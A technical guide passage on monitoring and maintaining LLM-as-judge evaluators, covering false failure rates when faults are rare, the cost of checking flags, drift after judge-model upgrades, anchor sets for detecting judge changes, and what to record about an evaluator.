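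Another way to save money is to run a cheap judge on every output and a better one on a sample. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) gives costs of $0.000195 per call for the cheap judge and $0.00156 for the better one. At 10,000 outputs a day, using the better judge on a fifth of them would bring the total to about $5 a day, compared with $16 for using it on all of them. Li also found that results should be tracked by topic, because a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a slight drop in quality on a single topic, while one that tracked each topic could.

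### When failures are rare

If 50 of 1,000 descriptions are bad, the product assertions catch about 37 of them (0.73 × 50) and wrongly fail about 370 of the 950 good ones (0.39 × 950). Only 9% of the descriptions they fail are actually bad, compared with 64% in the original set of 100, where 49 were bad. The assertions' error rates are the same in both cases, but a much larger share of the descriptions is now good.

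If *x* is the share of outputs that are bad, then:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{coverage} \times x}{\text{coverage} \times x + \text{FFR} \times (1 - x)}$$

Half the flags are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives:

$$\text{FFR} = \text{coverage} \times \frac{x}{1 - x}$$

With 5% bad outputs, the FFR would have to be 0.73 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.038, about a tenth of its actual value. The limit gets stricter as failures become rarer:

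| Bad outputs | Flags that are right with an FFR of 0.39 | FFR at which half would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 64% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.081 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.038 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.015 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.007 |

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect invented citations, shows the same effect. If 2% of citations are invented, one in every six to ten flags from the best general-purpose models is correct. For the models that flag the most citations, fewer than one in 35 flags is correct, even though these models detect at least 87% of the invented citations.

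MagicSchool had this problem on a large scale. Its judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model could not confirm 94% of those failures. The second model may have been wrong about some, but the team's own review of test cases, described earlier, also found that very few of the reported failures were real.

A small labelled set can't show that an FFR is low enough. LangChain's *Improving LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback* recommends starting with at least 20 labelled examples, balanced between good and bad. If a judge passes all ten good examples in such a set, the 95% interval for its FFR still reaches 0.28. Showing that the FFR is below 0.038 takes about 100 good outputs with no false failures. The guide also defines LangSmith's alignment score as raw agreement with the expert.

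The right FFR limit also depends on the criterion. Checking a flag is worthwhile if the share of flags that are right, multiplied by the cost of the fault, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose it costs the shop £2 to check a flag, £500 to publish a false health claim and £3 to publish a flat description. Checking flags for health claims pays off if more than one in 250 is right, while checking flags for tone pays off only if more than two in three are right.

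If 0.2% of descriptions contain a false health claim, 10% are flat in tone, and both judges have a coverage of 0.73, the highest worthwhile FFR is about 0.36 for the health-claim judge and 0.04 for the tone judge. The shop may still need a lower limit for health claims, since few shops have the staff to read a third of everything they publish. MagicSchool also uses different settings for different judges. Its judge of biased content flags a case after one failed run, while its judge of shallow answers flags a case only after five.

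### What is known about real use

Developers ran SPADE's public prototype more than 2,000 times, with 48 recorded downloads. These figures show that developers were interested in it, but not how much it helped them. Nobody clicked the "thumbs down" button, but Shankar and colleagues don't take this as proof that the assertions were good. Their abstract refers to over 2,000 pipelines, but a developer can run the same prompt several times and may never deploy the result.

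The fashion startup deployed SPADE's assertions in a pipeline that runs tens of thousands of times a day, but the number of runs doesn't show how many bad outfit suggestions the assertions caught or how many good ones they failed. In the researchers' test, the set chosen with subsumption caught 62% of bad outputs (coverage) and wrongly failed 22% of good ones (false failure rate, or FFR). At those rates, if the set graded 20,000 outputs a day and 5% were bad, it would catch 620 bad suggestions and wrongly fail about 4,200 good ones.

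Interviews suggest that many teams were not yet using LLM evaluators by early 2025. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people building products on language models. Only three used LLM judges, while 17 collected feedback from users. Teams often couldn't turn their results into improvements because they didn't know whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model was at fault. A lawyer's thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with an answer, so some teams added a menu of likely reasons. The sample is small and LLM judges have become more common since then, so these figures don't show how many teams use them now.

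A deployed judge can go unchecked for a long time. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined a judge of database queries that nobody had compared with human labels. The audit began after analysts noticed the judge rejecting reasonable queries. Its kappa with human labels was 0.04 on 234 queries chosen mainly from those it had flagged, and 0.42 on 200 random queries. The random sample is a better guide to the judge's everyday performance.

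Most of the false flags occurred because the judge saw the first rows of each query's result and treated unfamiliar but valid customer codes, such as "E" and "z", as errors. Hiding those rows cut the FFR on the 234 queries from 0.77 to 0.07, but it also cut coverage from 0.86 to 0.40. The team replaced the judge with a newer model, whose kappa on the random queries was 0.94. For high-stakes runs, the team uses three judges and sends a query to a person when they disagree, which happened on about 10% of the 234 queries.

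### Events that call for new grades

One EvalGen participant asked, "How do I maintain my evals over time?" and whether that meant repeating the whole process. Usually it doesn't, because most changes leave some of the old labels usable:

| Event | Labels that remain usable | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt changes | Old labels still test whether the evaluator recognises old faults, but not how it performs on new outputs | Random new outputs, some of them for the same inputs as before |
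| A new model writes the outputs | The same as for a new prompt | Random outputs from the new model, enough to estimate its own coverage and FFR |
| A new model acts as judge | All of them, because the outputs and the standard are the same | First the labelled outputs, then random recent ones and some on which the two judges disagree |
| New kinds of input arrive | Labels for the old kinds | Outputs for each new kind, with separate results |
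| Requirements change | Labels for criteria that stayed the same | Old outputs that the change affects, then new outputs close to the new limit |

In each case, the sample should include outputs that the evaluator passed, since flagged outputs alone don't show what it misses. Because a new prompt or model can also cause criteria drift, people should read some whole outputs before they grade individual criteria. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar routine for a recommendation system. At each major update, experts label recent outputs and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge has become much less accurate, the team fine-tunes it on the new labels.

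Teams should check a new judge model before it replaces the old one. At MagicSchool, the factual-accuracy pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor upgraded the model behind the judge, and the team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline. Using a fixed model version, where the vendor offers one, prevents such surprises until the vendor retires that version.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each, so a developer who read only the explanations could have missed the problem.

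Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on examples of known quality, with three checks in order:

1. If the new judge gives most examples the same score or barely separates good from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If it ranks the examples differently, beyond the variation between repeated runs, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. If it has only become stricter or more lenient, adjust its scores.

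A small audit can understate the change. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on opposite sides of the pass mark for 12.5% of the 48 audit examples but 33% of a larger pool. Adjusting the scores reduced the disagreement in the larger pool to 19%. For a pass/fail judge, the developer can compare coverage and the FFR on the saved test labels, then check a sample of recent outputs.

A judge can also become less accurate when only the outputs change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tuned judges of a shopping chatbot, then abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring responses. Compared with the original prompt, one tuned prompt had 58% lower error before the change, 12% higher error just after it, and 25% lower error after two more rounds of tuning.

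Retuning that prompt whenever the average error on the latest 20 grades reached 0.4 points, on a five-point scale, gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for a fixed schedule. But the experiment supplied a human grade for every response immediately. A developer who grades one output in 50 would have to wait for 1,000 outputs to collect 20 grades.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

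If the failure rate rises from 6% to 15% overnight, either the outputs or the judge may have changed. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called *anchors*, and regularly running the current judge on some of them. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In one test, Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, and the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

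A judge can become less accurate on new outputs while its anchor scores stay the same. Suppose the shop starts selling medical devices, and the positivity judge treats every required safety warning as a complaint. Its verdicts on old descriptions of shoes and bags won't change, so the developer needs fresh labels to find the problem. Each routine sample should therefore contain some recent outputs as well as anchors.

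Frequent checks also create false alarms. Li tested a common method that compares recent judge scores with human labels after every new observation, using a 5% significance level. This method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Even with one independent check a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.1% for each weekly check keeps the yearly risk near 5% but makes small changes harder to detect. Li instead uses a test that limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the developer checks.

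### What to record

Someone who takes over an evaluator needs to know what it is for and when its test results stop applying. Only six of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described documenting and sharing their evaluation practices. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a template of 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the prototypes, the final judge and its evaluation. Developers use the cards to record the model version and prompt, which alternatives they tried, why they stopped tuning, what the criteria miss and what harm a wrong result could cause. They also record how the team plans to maintain or retire the judge.

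The cards come from a review of earlier research, and it remains to be tested whether teams that complete them build better evaluators. Forty-five answers are also too many for a single assertion. A shorter record for the product descriptions, using the test results from the earlier reporting example, might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Weekly report on 500 random descriptions; not approved for blocking |
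| Standard | Version 3 of the criteria, approved by the head of content |
| Judge | Exact model version, date first used, prompt and settings |
| Development | Three prompts tried on 100 tuning labels; work stopped when a new version no longer helped |
| Test | Caught 34 of 40 bad descriptions and wrongly failed 16 of 160 good ones, in a random sample from May |
| Expected flags | About three in ten are right if 5% of descriptions are bad |
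| Known gaps | No test on medical devices; may miss invented quotations |
| Harm from errors | A missed health claim could mislead a customer; a false flag costs two minutes of checking |
| Grade again | After any event in the table above, and on 50 random descriptions each month |
| Owner | The person who can change the criteria or switch the evaluator off |

The developer should keep this record with the evaluator's code and prompts, and save the old version whenever an entry changes. If a failure rate in an old report looks wrong, a colleague can find out which judge and criteria produced it.
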